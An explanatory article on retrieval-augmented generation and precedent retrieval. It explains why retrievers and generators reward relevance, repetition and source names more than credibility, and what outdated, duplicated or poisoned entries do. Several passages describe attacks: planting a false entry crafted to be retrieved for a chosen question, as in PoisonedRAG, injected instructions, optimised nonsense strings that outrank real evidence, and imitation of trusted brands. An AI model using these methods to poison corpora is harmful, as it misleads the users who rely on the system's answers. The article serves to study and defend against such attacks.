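# Retrieving Precedents from Corpora with Unverified or Poisoned Entries

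## What a retrieved precedent is and how it is found

A retrieved precedent is a stored item that an AI system looks up because it resembles the current case, and then uses to guide its decision. The collection of stored items is the corpus, and each item is an entry. A corpus may hold encyclopaedia passages, news articles, company files, labelled examples, court judgments, or a software agent's records of its own work. Many corpora have millions of entries, too many to check by hand.

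The best-known design of this kind is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A retriever searches the corpus for entries close to the user's question. A language model, called the generator, then uses those entries to write the answer.

A precedent stays in the corpus as readable text, so an operator can correct or delete it, and the next answer can reflect the change. Training on an example instead slightly shifts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the example's effect can't simply be removed afterwards. Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of changing the corpus, using 82 world leadership posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked one system questions such as "Who is the President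 of Peru?", first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy, without retraining it in between. With the copy that matched the date, the system named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong copy, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. A system that follows its corpus this closely also follows it when the corpus is out of date.

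Engineers can turn a retrieved precedent into a training example. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that trains a small add-on memory to reproduce the effect of retrieved evidence, so the model no longer has to search for it. After that training, deleting the original entry from the corpus would presumably no longer undo its effect.

A precedent is information the model can draw on, whereas an instruction is a command. In a RAG system both can reach the generator as text in the same prompt, which makes them easy to confuse. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, therefore separates misleading evidence from text that carries instructions. For example, a false statement that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is misleading evidence, while a sentence ordering the model to answer "Tim Cook" is an instruction. Hiding an instruction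 in an entry is a form of prompt injection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions reliably, but a false precedent contains no command for such a detector to find.

### Four kinds of precedent

The simplest kind of retrieved precedent is the labelled example in nearest-neighbour classification. An e-mail filter of this type compares a new message with stored messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and finds the five closest. It then classifies the new message by a vote among their labels, without using a generator. If four of the five are marked as spam, the new message goes to the spam folder.

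In RAG, the precedent is a passage of text that the generator reads before answering a question. If the question is who runs a company, the passage might be an encyclopaedia paragraph naming its chief executive.

Agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions, can use their own past experience. A customer-service agent might settle a complaint by reissuing a payment, store a note of what it did, and retrieve that note when a similar complaint arrives. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examines error in a store that the agent itself writes to. In one of its tests, 93.8% of the lines that a retriever returned using similarity alone were on topic. That figure doesn't measure whether the lines were true.

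The last kind of precedent is the court decision, which is where the term comes from. A lawyer with a new case looks for earlier judgments on similar facts, and software can now do part of this search. *Enhancing Legal Case Retrieval via Scaling High-quality Synthetic Query-Candidate Pairs* (2024) ranks past cases with much the same arithmetic that a RAG system uses to rank passages. Court decisions can also carry legal authority, which similarity scores do not measure.

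### From corpus to answer

To build their corpus, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, took the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, removed tables and information boxes, and split the articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. They put the article's title in front of each passage. Apart from the title, a passage lacks any context or correction that the rest of the article would have provided.

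Next, a neural network called an encoder turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Karpukhin and colleagues' system). Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that lie close together. The operator runs this step once, before any questions arrive, and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question comes in, an encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length. Some systems use the same encoder for questions and passages, while others use a separate one for each.

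The retriever then scores each entry against the question. In Zou and colleagues' notation, lightly adapted, the score is

S(Q,T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where Q is the question, T is an entry, f and g are the two encoders, and Sim is a measure of how close two embeddings are. The usual choices for Sim are the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts.

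Zou and colleagues use the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as their illustration. The example here scores entries against that question using the real procedure, but with invented embeddings of two numbers instead of hundreds. If the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), an entry naming Sam Altman as the CEO of OpenAI since 2019, with embedding (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. An entry recording that Tim Cook became the CEO of Apple in 2011, at (1, 0), scores 0.60 because it also concerns a technology company's chief executive, though not the right one. An entry about the Danube, at (0.8, −0.6), scores 0.

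The retriever keeps the k entries with the highest scores, called the top-k, and drops the rest, which then play no part in answering the question. In Zou and colleagues' default set-up, k is 5 and the corpus holds 2,681,468 texts, so the retriever keeps roughly one entry in half a million.

Finally the generator receives the question, the top-k entries and a standing prompt from the operator, and writes its answer, in this case "Sam Altman". How it divides its attention among the entries is a separate matter from how the retriever ranked them. In Lewis and colleagues' original design the two were tied together by a formula. One version of their system worked out how probable an answer was given each entry alone, and then took a weighted sum:

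p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), summed over the top-k entries z

Here x is the question, y the answer, and p(z|x) a weight that rises with the retrieval score. A high score therefore counted twice, because it helped the entry get into the top-k and then increased its weight in the result. In the standard pipeline in Tran and colleagues' survey, the generator reads all the entries together instead of computing a weighted sum over them.

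Systems score entries in several ways. Before embeddings became practical, most used keyword formulas such as BM25, which gives entries higher scores for sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the useful passage says "villain". Keyword search would struggle to match the two terms, but embeddings can. Many systems now combine methods. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares keyword search, embedding search and a hybrid that merges their rankings by summing 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across both lists. Each search returns at most 40 candidates, which a slower model can then rerank by reading the claim and each candidate together. Reranking is limited to a shortlist because the model can't process these pairs before the query arrives. All these methods compare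 the words of the query with the words of the entry, without using outside evidence of whether the entry is true.

### How a retriever is trained

An encoder has to learn which texts belong together. Karpukhin and colleagues gave theirs tens of thousands of questions, each with a passage that answers it (the positive, T⁺) and a number of passages that do not (the negatives, T⁻), and adjusted the encoders to make this quantity small:

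L = −log [ exp S(Q,T⁺) / ( exp S(Q,T⁺) + Σ exp S(Q,T⁻) ) ]

L shrinks as the positive's score rises above the negatives' scores, so training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Most negatives need no extra collection, because in a batch of 128 questions, each question can use the other 127 questions' passages as its negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues added one harder negative per question, a passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer. Training on only 1,000 pairs was enough to beat BM25. With full training on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages included the answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still uses the same approach but selects the hard negatives more carefully. Contriever, the retriever in Zou and colleagues' default set-up, learned without labelled questions,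 from pairs of segments cut from the same document.

The formula has no term for whether a passage is true. Only the choice of positives comes close, and that choice can be rough. For three of their five datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues had questions and answers but no passages, so they used the highest-ranked BM25 passage containing the answer's words as the positive, even though such a passage may not answer the question.

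### What the score measures

A high score is therefore evidence only of resemblance. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 retrievers and rerankers built from language models with the language models they came from. The test gave the opening of a factual text and four continuations, one true and three with a single detail altered. A retriever's choice was the continuation whose embedding was closest to that of the opening, and a language model's choice was the one to which it assigned the highest probability. The original models typically got 60–70% right, while the retrievers mostly got 25–35%, where guessing would give 25%. When Wu and colleagues reworded the true continuations to look less like the opening, a retriever and a reranker each kept only about 30% of the answers they had previously got right.

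This was a sentence-completion test, not ordinary search. All four continuations are on topic and nearly identical, and search tools aren't designed to rank such candidates, so the result doesn't show that retrievers search badly. But it does mean that when a corpus holds a true statement and a near copy with one false detail, the score is little help in choosing between them. Image search has a similar weakness. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that adding a plausible but false detail to a correct description can raise its match score with the picture.

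Retrievers also respond to some features that hardly count as resemblance. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect and found that retrievers favour short documents, names spelled exactly as in the query, repeated names, and matches near the beginning. When they combined these features in a document that lacked the answer, even the best retrievers picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. *NONSENSE* (2026) presents strings of mostly non-alphabetic characters that share no words with the query but still outrank genuine evidence. These strings came from deliberate optimisation, and random strings almost never rank as high, so ordinary corpora are unlikely to contain them by accident.

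Some retriever preferences come from the training data. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. Retrievers trained on human relevance labels favoured the machine-written text in almost every case. On a scale from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human), Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012 on one dataset after such training. Huang and colleagues suggest that passages labelled "relevant" tend to be more fluent than the rest, as machine text also is, and that retrievers learn to use fluency as a shortcut. The shift is well supported, but fluency looks like a small part of the cause, since its correlation with individual scores was never stronger than −0.033 (negative because the measure is higher for less predictable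 text).

The claim that retrievers are indifferent to facts needs qualifying, because encoders start as language models and keep some of what those models learned. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences identical except for the answer. The more strongly the underlying model favoured one answer, the more the retriever tended to favour the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. A weaker version of the effect persisted even when the sentence with the familiar answer was about the wrong relation. This bias would look like a preference for truth when what the model learned is correct and current, but it favours outdated answers when the facts have changed since training, and people often install a retriever because facts change.

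### How an entry can fail

An entry that reaches the top-k may be irrelevant, it may be wrong by mistake, or someone may have made it wrong on purpose.

Fayyaz and colleagues give a clear example of irrelevance. The question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A text that repeated the game's title three times and mentioned its mixed reviews scored higher than a text that named the publisher, Ubisoft. The higher-scoring text could be entirely true, and it would be useful for a question about the reviews. Irrelevance is a mismatch between an entry and a question, so nobody can remove it from a corpus in advance. Retrievers can also miss useful entries. *LUCid* (2026) finds that they do poorly when the helpful memory is on a different topic from the query. For example, a retriever might miss a note about a user's peanut allergy when the user asks where to eat in Bangkok.

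Mistakes are a property of the entry itself. A 2016 article on a president who has since left office was right when it was written but misleads a reader in 2018. Other entries were never right. Lewis and colleagues conceded that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual". An unverified entry is one whose correctness nobody has checked, so it may be right, wrong or out of date.

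A poisoned entry is one that an attacker has written or altered to change the system's output. In Zou and colleagues' example, the attacker adds a text claiming that Tim Cook has been the CEO of OpenAI since 2024. The text is on topic, and the scoring formula has no term for whether an entry is true, so in the two-number illustration it would score about the same as the true entry, near 0.96.

The wording of a false entry may not reveal whether it is an honest mistake or was planted by an attacker, because a confused blogger could have written the same sentence in good faith. Honest mistakes arise without regard to what users will later ask, so one false entry among a million will rarely be among the five retrieved to answer a question. An attacker chooses the question first and writes the entry to be retrieved for it.

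## Relevance, credibility and influence: what the system attends to

The generator may copy an entry that reaches the top-k, combine it with others, or write what it would have written without it. Three easily confused properties matter at this stage. An entry is relevant if it is about the question. It is credible if there is reason to believe it, such as its author's record of accuracy or independent evidence that agrees with it. It is influential if removing or altering it would change the answer.

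Suppose someone asks how many people live in Newport, Wales. An anonymous forum post that guesses at the number is relevant but not credible, and it has no influence if the generator ignores it. A statistics office's table of Scottish house prices is credible but irrelevant, and it doesn't affect the answer. An unsigned page about Newport, Rhode Island, is neither relevant nor credible, but it has influence if the generator copies its population figure.

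A successful poisoned entry is relevant and influential but not credible, and checking the answer against the retrieved text won't expose it. If a planted entry names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI and the generator answers "Tim Cook", the answer matches its source. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a review of research on how language models look for information, therefore distinguishes whether a passage supports a claim from whether the passage's source is reliable.

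### Attention as a weighted average

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To compute the next token, its attention mechanism scores each earlier token by how well it matches the current position. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model uses the weights to average the information from those tokens:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all items j

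output = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ, summed over all items i

Here sᵢ is the score of item i, wᵢ is its attention weight, and vᵢ is its value, a list of numbers that represents the item's content. The score comes from a dot product, as in many retrievers. The formula has no separate term for whether the text is true or who wrote it.

Suppose four passages, each treated as a single item, have scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(3) is about 20.09, the four exponentials sum to about 28.24. Each of the first three passages gets a weight of 2.72 / 28.24, or about 0.10, and the fourth gets 20.09 / 28.24, or about 0.71. A two-point lead gives the fourth passage more than seven times the weight of any other.

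The weights always add up to 1, so one passage can gain weight only if others lose it. They depend only on the differences between scores, so they would stay at 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.71 if all four scores fell by the same amount. Four poor matches therefore receive the same total weight as four good ones.

A real model repeats this calculation in many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. To get one number per passage, *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights over all layers and heads, then adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to the most-attended tokens in each passage. The paper uses the result to look for poisoned entries, but it describes attention only as a proxy and doesn't claim that it measures a passage's causal effect on the answer.

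### Why an attention weight is not influence

The small example can show why they are so careful. Suppose all four passages have a value of 1, as they might if they agreed with one another. The weighted average is then 1. If someone removes the fourth passage, which has 71% of the attention, the other three get a third of the weight each and the average is still 1, so the fourth passage had no influence on the result.

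Now suppose the first passage has a value of 10 and the other three still have a value of 1. The weighted average is about 1.87, compared with 1 without the first passage, so a passage with a tenth of the attention nearly doubles the output. In a real model, later layers transform this output again before the model produces a word, so a weight in one layer is even weaker evidence about the final answer.

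A direct way to measure influence is to remove a passage and run the model again. For an answer y to a question q, the influence of passage i is

I(i) = p(y | q, all k passages) − p(y | q, all passages except i)

Suppose the probability of the answer "Tim Cook" is 0.80 with all five passages and 0.05 without the planted one. The planted passage's influence on the answer is then 0.75. Measuring the influence of all five passages takes six runs, one with the full set and five that each leave out a different passage.

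Measuring a passage's influence by removing it can mislead in two ways. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one alone may not change the answer, so both look harmless until someone removes them together. Deleting an entry from the corpus instead of the prompt also lets the next-ranked entry into the top-k, so the measurement combines the effect of losing one passage with the effect of adding another.

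Many experiments alter one feature of a passage instead and keep the rest fixed. When the answer is a number, the result can show how far a source pulled it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives a model conflicting estimates from four sources and calculates

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the estimate of the source under study, and c is the average of the others. If the others average 100, the source under study gives 140 and the model answers 110, the index is 0.25. The source has pulled the answer a quarter of the way from the others' average to its own figure.

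### Overlap with the question

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early experiment on real web pages, found that relevance influenced models' answers much more than signs of credibility did. The researchers had GPT-4 write contentious questions like "is aspartame linked to cancer", and used Google to collect pages on each side. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, in both orders, and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it, against at least five opposing paragraphs. For LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the five models, the data covered 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

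Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening line that repeated the question substantially raised a paragraph's win rate, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references, adding more information or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate.

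This is strong evidence about how those models responded to wording, but the effect may not carry over to more capable models, because similarity between the paragraph and the question correlated with a higher win rate in every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment can show that references in the text made little difference, but not how a model treats a passage when the publisher is identified.

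Later work confirms that a passage can mislead a model just by being on topic. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied passages that look relevant but lack the answer. They gave a model the question with one such passage and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer wasn't there. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

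DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

A passage counted as a hard distractor if its score was above 0.8. With embedding-based retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one among the top ten results. Adding a hard distractor to a prompt that also contained the right passage cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, by about six percentage points. Retrievers that were better at finding useful passages also found stronger distractors, presumably because both kinds of passage resemble the question.

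### Repetition

If several independent witnesses agree, that is a reason to believe them. Copies of one witness's statement add nothing. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models respond to the difference, using invented facts about invented people, places and organisations so that no model could know the answers from training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to choose between the two answers. They measured the effect of naming sources as

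SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. They averaged the result over all pairs and both orders. When each table appeared once, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users. When they printed the social media table twice under the same username, the preference score moved by 30.04 points on average, and every model favoured the repeated claim. Two copies under different usernames moved it by 33.90 points. When they listed both usernames above a single copy, the score moved by only 6.17 points, and the models still favoured the government. Nearly all of the effect came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second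 user.

Attention may explain this. If three tables have equal attention scores, the two that agree together get two-thirds of the weight, even if one is a copy of the other. Schuster and colleagues measured answers rather than attention, so this explanation is still a guess.

Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment, but a real corpus has paraphrases, quotations and partial copies that are harder to find. They also point out that deleting repeated claims without considering their sources would be a mistake, since sources sometimes reach the same conclusion independently.

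### Position

The order of the passages can also change the answer, which seemed to be a serious problem in 2023. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 real search questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last, and worse when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%, and in the worst cases it was below the 56.1% the model achieved with no documents.

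The U-shaped pattern did not always hold for longer prompts. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text at the end. On long inputs, they often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning, although some Llama models still favoured the beginning.

Position seems to matter much less in ordinary retrieval. Cuconasu and colleagues repeated the controlled test with one useful passage among four weak distractors, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.00% to 82.73% depending on where the useful passage stood. When they gave the same model the top five passages from a real retriever, its accuracy was 68.53% with the passages in ranked order, 71.00% in random order, and 71.73% with the top-ranked passages in the model's best positions. None of the orderings they tried did significantly better than random shuffling,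 either for this model or for three Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that useful passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so moving the top-ranked passages to a favourable position helps both. The result contradicts the idea that reordering a handful of passages will do much for accuracy. It covers only short lists of passages, though, so the older problem may still affect very long prompts.

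### Stated authority and date

The source hierarchy in Schuster and colleagues' experiment shows that a source's name can change a model's answer. The models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Circulation and follower counts are rough signs of credibility at best, since an obscure source can be right when a popular one is wrong.

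*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on items with the same meaning but different source names. Some of the resulting preferences were sensible. When the models chose readings for a seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* label counted mostly within the journal's area of expertise. A medical paper with that label won 96% of the time, but a computer vision paper with the same label won only 19%.

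Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its social media handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted brand. An older study, *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), found that models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had produced them.

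An agent's preference for a source can even outweigh the quality of the item. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers in response to 4,822 requests. A separate model judged how many of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing its source. The researchers then examined pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent chose exactly one of them. The median rate of choosing the worse item was 68% when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavoured one, and 2% when the sources were reversed.

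These pairs might have differed in ways that the judge missed, so Song and colleagues also swapped the displayed sources without changing the titles or descriptions. The models selected a shopping result more often when it displayed a preferred source instead of a disfavoured one, by 19.2 to 64.7 percentage points depending on the model. The effect was smaller for hotels, at 2.5 to 24.1 points. Because only the source changed, the swap measures influence directly. These choices weren't necessarily all mistakes, since a shop's reputation can be a fair reason to buy from it when the listing leaves something out.

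A model can also identify the better source without following it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gave models the track records of competing sources. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record about 99 to 100% of the time, yet swapping the records changed their final choices by only 0 to 4.0 percentage points. Other models recognised the better source about as well but changed their choices far more. Asking a model which source is more reliable is therefore a poor test of whether reliability affects its answers. Schuster and colleagues similarly found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly about credibility stated the opposite preference to the one it showed in its behaviour.

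Dates matter for the same reason. Wan and colleagues cite two pages that conflict on whether the Florida panther is close to extinction, one describing a collapse in numbers and the other a later recovery. Both could be accurate for their time, but a model that receives the text without the dates has little basis for choosing the current one. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varies several features of evidence, including its recency, source and amount of detail.

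### Agreement with what the model has learned

According to Schuster and colleagues, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) shows that generators favour retrieved passages that agree with the answers they learned in training. Like the corresponding bias in retrievers, this does harm when the facts have changed since training, but it can help when an attacker contradicts something true.

*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) hid a statement in a long text and asked GPT-4 Turbo to find it. The model scored 68.2% when the statement was about the best thing to do in San Francisco and conflicted with what the model had probably learned about the city. It scored 93.7% when the statement was about Thornfield Hollow, an invented place. The tests also differed in other ways, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap, but the direction fits the other evidence.

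Prior knowledge doesn't reliably protect a model, though, and one that first rejects a false claim can still be swayed by carefully prepared evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) scored how far models accepted false claims before and after reading deceptive evidence developed over several rounds. On one group of claims, Qwen-turbo's average score rose from 1.28 to 3.00 by the third round.

Users may not learn that the passages disagreed. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting answers in texts of about 1,000 words, and the models almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged explanation, but when some tests dropped this requirement, the models still failed to report most of the conflicts.

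### Does training for relevance lead to neglect of credibility?

One explanation for these results is that developers train the systems to find relevant text but not to assess its credibility. This argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

It starts from the premise that training rewards relevance and not credibility, which is true of retrievers trained with the loss function in the previous section.

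The argument then assumes that nothing else in the training makes up for this. That is plausible for a retriever trained on Wikipedia alone, where every passage has the same publisher, so the retriever can't learn from differences between sources. The assumption is much weaker for a generator, which learns from text that constantly mentions who reported what. Schuster and colleagues suggest that human views about credibility enter models through their training data. Developers can also reward good judgment directly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes grading rules under which an answer fails if it draws a confident conclusion from low-authority sources alone or ignores clear differences in date.

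The next premise is that a system keeps using cues that predicted the right answer in training, even after they stop doing so. Song and colleagues tested this by training three small models to choose which of two products from invented shops better met a request. One shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product 70.1–75.1% of the time. When the name had been on the better product in only half the training pairs, they chose it 49.4–51.0% of the time.

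This supports the premise but complicates the conclusion. Although the training rewarded only how well a product met the request, the models learned to use the product's source as a shortcut rather than neglect it. This shortcut would fail whenever a favoured name appeared on a bad item.

Finally, the argument needs relevance and credibility to come apart in use, as they do in outdated and poisoned entries.

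Together the premises make a good case that retrievers neglect credibility, but that conclusion is too strong for generators, because source names sometimes change their choices by tens of percentage points. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a source's influence on a generator is poorly matched to its credibility. A model may recognise that a source is reliable but hardly use that information, or it may follow the reliable source until a less reliable one repeats itself.

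Defenders of newer models object that these models can reason about sources when asked, and some evidence supports this. The Qwen models in *What Counts as Evidence?* could identify the better record almost perfectly. Developers can also build the request into the system. For example, one prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) instructs a model to re-examine conflicting documents and think about which sources are most reliable.

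When Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition, the effect of repetition weakened, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. They got better results by further training one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without repeated text, and combining this with an instruction about credibility. In a comparison between government sources and unattributed claims, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, while the preference for government sources fell only from 29.6 to 21.5.

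Khan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore their source preferances was largely ineffective. Song and colleagues told five models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, and the rate at which they chose the preferred shop's product changed by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. That rate fell by 7.4 to 22.5 points when the researchers told the models that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap. But that instruction only replaced one assumption about a shop with another, and the operator had to know in advance which shop the model disfavoured.

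Reasoning before answering does not guarantee better judgment either. In *The Facade of Truth*, Qwen-turbo's score for accepting false claims rose from 1.28 to 3.00 with reasoning on, compared with 1.38 to 2.37 with it off. This result covers only one model and one group of claims, but reasoning may give well-made deceptive evidence more opportunities to mislead the model.

The objection could still prove right for the strongest models. Schuster and colleagues did not allow step-by-step reasoning, and none of the three tests of instructions used the largest models released in 2026. But even a model that reasons well about sources needs information about them. In nine of the eleven models in Song and colleagues' experiment, restoring the web address alone produced more than 80% of the effect of revealing the source. A pipeline that passes on only the text of a passage omits information the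 model would need to judge who wrote it.

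## Unverified entries: mistakes made without an attacker

Many misleading entries reach a corpus without anyone meaning harm. An unverified entry may be good, but when it isn't, the reason affects what an operator can do about it.

Some unverified entries are outdated, such as a court decision that a higher court has since overruled. Others were never true, such as a decision that a language model invented. A duplicated entry adds no evidence, even when it is accurate. Machine-generated entries may be right or wrong, but they carry a particular risk because one language model can write thousands of entries with the same mistake.

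An entry can have several of these faults at once. A travel page that a language model wrote by paraphrasing last year's bus timetable is outdated, largely duplicated and machine-generated. A date would help a reader notice that the page is outdated, but it wouldn't reveal that the page isn't independent of the timetable.

### A vote among five precedents

The effect of unverified entries is easiest to calculate for a nearest-neighbour classifier, such as the e-mail filter that takes a vote among five stored messages. Suppose there are two possible labels and each retrieved label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong when at least three of the five labels are wrong:

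P(vote wrong) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five labels are wrong, 5 ways to choose which four, and one way for all five to be wrong. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probabilities of these three cases are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so the majority vote is wrong 0.86% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the vote is wrong 16.3% of the time. Voting removes more than nine-tenths of the error when 10% of labels are wrong, but less than half when 30% are.

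If all five entries are copies of one source, they are all right or all wrong together, so the vote is wrong as often as the source is, 10% or 30% of the time. Three copies have the same effect, because three of five votes are a majority regardless of the other two.

| The five retrieved entries | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.86% | 16.3% |
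| Two copies of one source, three independent | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Three or more copies of one source | 10% | 30% |

Correlation between errors can therefore matter more than the number of errors. If five independent entries are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Five copies of a source that is wrong 10% of the time give a wrong vote 10% of the time. The independent entries would each need an error rate of almost 25% to do as badly.

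Errors can be correlated even when nobody copied anything. Suppose an annotator misunderstood the instructions and marked every message from a pharmacy as spam. Even if only 2% of the labels in the corpus are wrong, a search for precedents for a new pharmacy message will return five mislabeled entries. Similarity search makes this more likely because it picks entries that are alike, and these often share an author, annotator or source. The average error rate for the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to the error rate near a particular query.

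A generator doesn't count votes in this way, so the percentages don't apply to RAG. But Schuster and colleagues' experiment with repeated claims showed that copies can mislead generators too.

### What nearest neighbours can achieve at best

The classical result on this subject is more encouraging. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, asked how well a classifier would do if it had an unlimited supply of labelled cases and copied the label of the single nearest one. They compared its error rate, R, with the Bayes error, R*, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the same information. The Bayes error is often above zero because cases that look identical can have different labels. With two labels, they proved that

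R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

so copying the nearest case is never more than twice as bad as the best possible method.

The factor of two arises because either the new message or its nearest stored neighbour can be an exception. If a kind of message is spam 90% of the time, the best classifier always answers "spam" and is wrong 10% of the time. In an unlimited corpus, the nearest stored message is practically identical to the new one, so each has a 10% chance of being legitimate. Copying the stored label fails when exactly one of the two is legitimate, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A vote among five such neighbours would be wrong about 10.7% of the time, close to the minimum of 10%.

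The theorem assumes that the stored cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. Duplicates break independence, and outdated entries come from a distribution that no longer applies. A bigger corpus doesn't fix either problem, so the guarantee is weakest for corpora that people assemble from whatever is available.

### Wrong labels in the examples a model reads

Language models can also work from labelled examples through in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved cases followed by a new one, and the model answers without any change to its weights. If a retriever supplies the solved cases, they are precedents, and it matters whether their labels affect the model's answer.

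In an influential early study, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels on the examples in a prompt hardly reduced performance. They tested six language models, each with two prediction methods, on 26 datasets, with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. Replacing the text of the examples with unrelated sentences lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they compared. They concluded that the examples mainly show a model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer.

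Random labels are a mild test, though, because in a task with two labels about half of them are right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples. They also drew the examples at random from the training data, whereas a retriever would pick those closest to the query.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested systematic errors by reversing the labels on the examples in the prompt. A model would keep its usual accuracy if it ignored the reversed labels and score 0% if it followed them perfectly. The GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing. Larger models in the study scored below that level because they had learned the reversed rule from the prompt, so the more capable models followed bad precedents more closely.

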